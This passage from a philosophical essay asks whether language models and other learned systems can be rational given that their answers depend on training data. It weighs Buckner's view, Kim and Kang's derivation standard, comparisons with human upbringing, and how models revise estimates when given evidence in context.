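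Buckner treats AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go better than human grandmasters, similarly. Its developers said it learned from a blank slate. Marcus objected that it had a built-in method of searching possible moves and that the developers had tuned parts of its network to Go. Buckner thinks the search method is acceptable if it works equally well in many other domains, but concedes the tuning is more suspect.

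Buckner's case supports the possibility that a system trained on data can be rational, but it doesn't show that any particular model reasons well. The same general operations that let a network learn what cats look like also let it learn that capital letters go with default. But his opponents' view doesn't support the argument from data, because innate principles have a history too. If human ancestors had faced different conditions, people might have been born with different principles. If an answer can't be rational because a different history would have produced a different answer, then answers that depend on naturally selected principles are ruled out along with those that depend on training data.

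### Must a learner derive its answers?

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, set a far stricter standard, under which much of the objection would hold. They start from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that a machine computes a value exactly when a formal system of arithmetic can derive it. They then define learning as successful computation. A machine learns a function only if each value it returns has a *proper* derivation, one whose premises are all axioms, definitions or records of what has happened, or follow from these. A derivation is a *mere* derivation if it also needs a global assumption about the data that no finite record can establish, such as that past and future cases are independent draws from one population.

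Kim and Kang apply this to true probabilities, such as the chance of rain tomorrow. They hold that a machine learns one only if its estimates converge to the true probability (the Truth Condition) and it properly derives that they will (the Assurance Condition). They consider a machine a lucky guesser if its estimates converge but it can't prove that they will.

They argue that the guarantees of learning theory fail this test because such guarantees are circular when the target is a true probability. To count how often its forecasts are wrong, the machine would need the true probability, which is what it is meant to learn. Observing the weather doesn't reveal that probability, because rain can fall whether its probability was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The assumption of identical draws addresses this problem by supposing that the probability was the same on every day in the sample.

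The charge of circularity seems too strong. Someone who assumes that a coin has the same chance of heads on every toss hasn't assumed what that chance is, and still has to toss it to find out. She relies on an unproved premise, which is a different fault from assuming her conclusion. The charge also doesn't apply to the clerk's case, where the target is a decision anyone can read from the file, and errors are easy to count.

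The paper's positive example shows how much the standard excludes. Kim and Kang prove that a machine can learn the probability of a sentence in an "ideal corpus", a finite collection of everything that people in some group said or wrote up to a certain time, because the record fixes that probability. Similarly, a lender with complete files could derive that 7% of its past borrowers defaulted, but it could not derive that the next applicant has a 7% chance of defaulting without assuming that she resembles them. Kim and Kang acknowledge that their result doesn't cover sentences that nobody has used before, and they leave that case open. People can't prove that the future will resemble the past either, so by this standard a doctor would not learn from drug trials.

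Still, one of their observations is useful. With other training data, a language model might have proposed a different mathematical proof or none, but a proof that passes a checker such as Lean is valid anyway. There is no similar check for a single forecast that an applicant has a 23% chance of default. So dependence on training data matters most for answers that nobody can verify on their own merits.

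### Upbringing and second thoughts

In 1950, the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested building a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. People's answers depend on their history too. Someone raised in another country or century would speak another language and probably hold other views on religion and politics. If such dependence ruled out rationality, nearly everything anyone believes would fail to be rational.

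By itself, this comparison shows only that we should treat people and machines alike, and a sceptic could conclude that neither is rational. The comparison is also imperfect, because a child drops a cup and sees it break, whereas a language model in pre-training learns mostly from what people wrote about cups. An agent that learns by reinforcement is closer to the child in this respect, because its own actions affect what happens next.

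A better defense of human rationality is that people can examine what they were taught. Suppose the clerk's father brought her up to believe that self-employed people are bad risks. She can go through the files, find that the self-employed repay as often as anyone else, and change her mind. Her upbringing then no longer explains her belief, or at least not in the same way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* makes a related claim, that induction in science has to work together with experimental testing and rational revision of beliefs.

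The credit scorer has no such ability, because its form has fields for income and debts but none for evidence that some of its training records were misleading. Only the lender can act on that evidence, by correcting the records and retraining the scorer. A language model can at least receive such evidence, because developers and users can include it in the model's *context*, the text the model processes before it answers.

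Suppose the lender's model estimates from its training data that 10% of self-employed borrowers default. A user then gives it the records of 300 such borrowers, of whom 12, or 4%, defaulted. If the original estimate deserves as much weight as the records of 100 borrowers, the new estimate should be (10 + 12)/(100 + 300), or 5.5%. The right weight is debatable, but whatever it is, the estimate should fall. It should fall further if the user supplies 3,000 similar records with the same default rate, and it should hardly change if the user supplies only an email from a stranger insisting that the self-employed always repay. A model that changed its estimate as much for the email as for the records would be deferring to its user rather than examining what it had learned.

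A harder test would use evidence about the training data. A user could explain that one branch had retyped defaulters' files in capitals, and then submit pairs of applications that differed only in their capitals. If the model had been marking down the applications in capitals and now stopped, it would have responded to a reason for distrusting something it had learned. If its reply accepted that capitals were irrelevant but it still marked down those applications, the reply would be weak evidence that it had responded to that reason.

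The evidence suggests that models can do part of this. In the tests by Imran and colleagues and in *AGM-Bench*, models responded to new information but often revised their beliefs too little or in the wrong places. Neither study used the strongest current models or ran the harder test of asking a model to correct for a known flaw in its training data. People are not reliable at revising their beliefs either.

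When a model revises an answer, the revision usually doesn't last beyond the conversation. This limits what the model learns, but it doesn't make the revised answer any less responsive to the evidence available at the time.

A critic could add that the model's way of weighing evidence also came from its training, so with other data it would have revised its estimate differently or not at all. That is true, but the clerk also learned to trust files over family opinion, perhaps from a good teacher. Neither can judge everything they have learned without relying on some of it. They can test one thing they have learned against others and against new evidence. If a model did this well, its answers would depend on its training partly because that training had taught it to respond to reasons.
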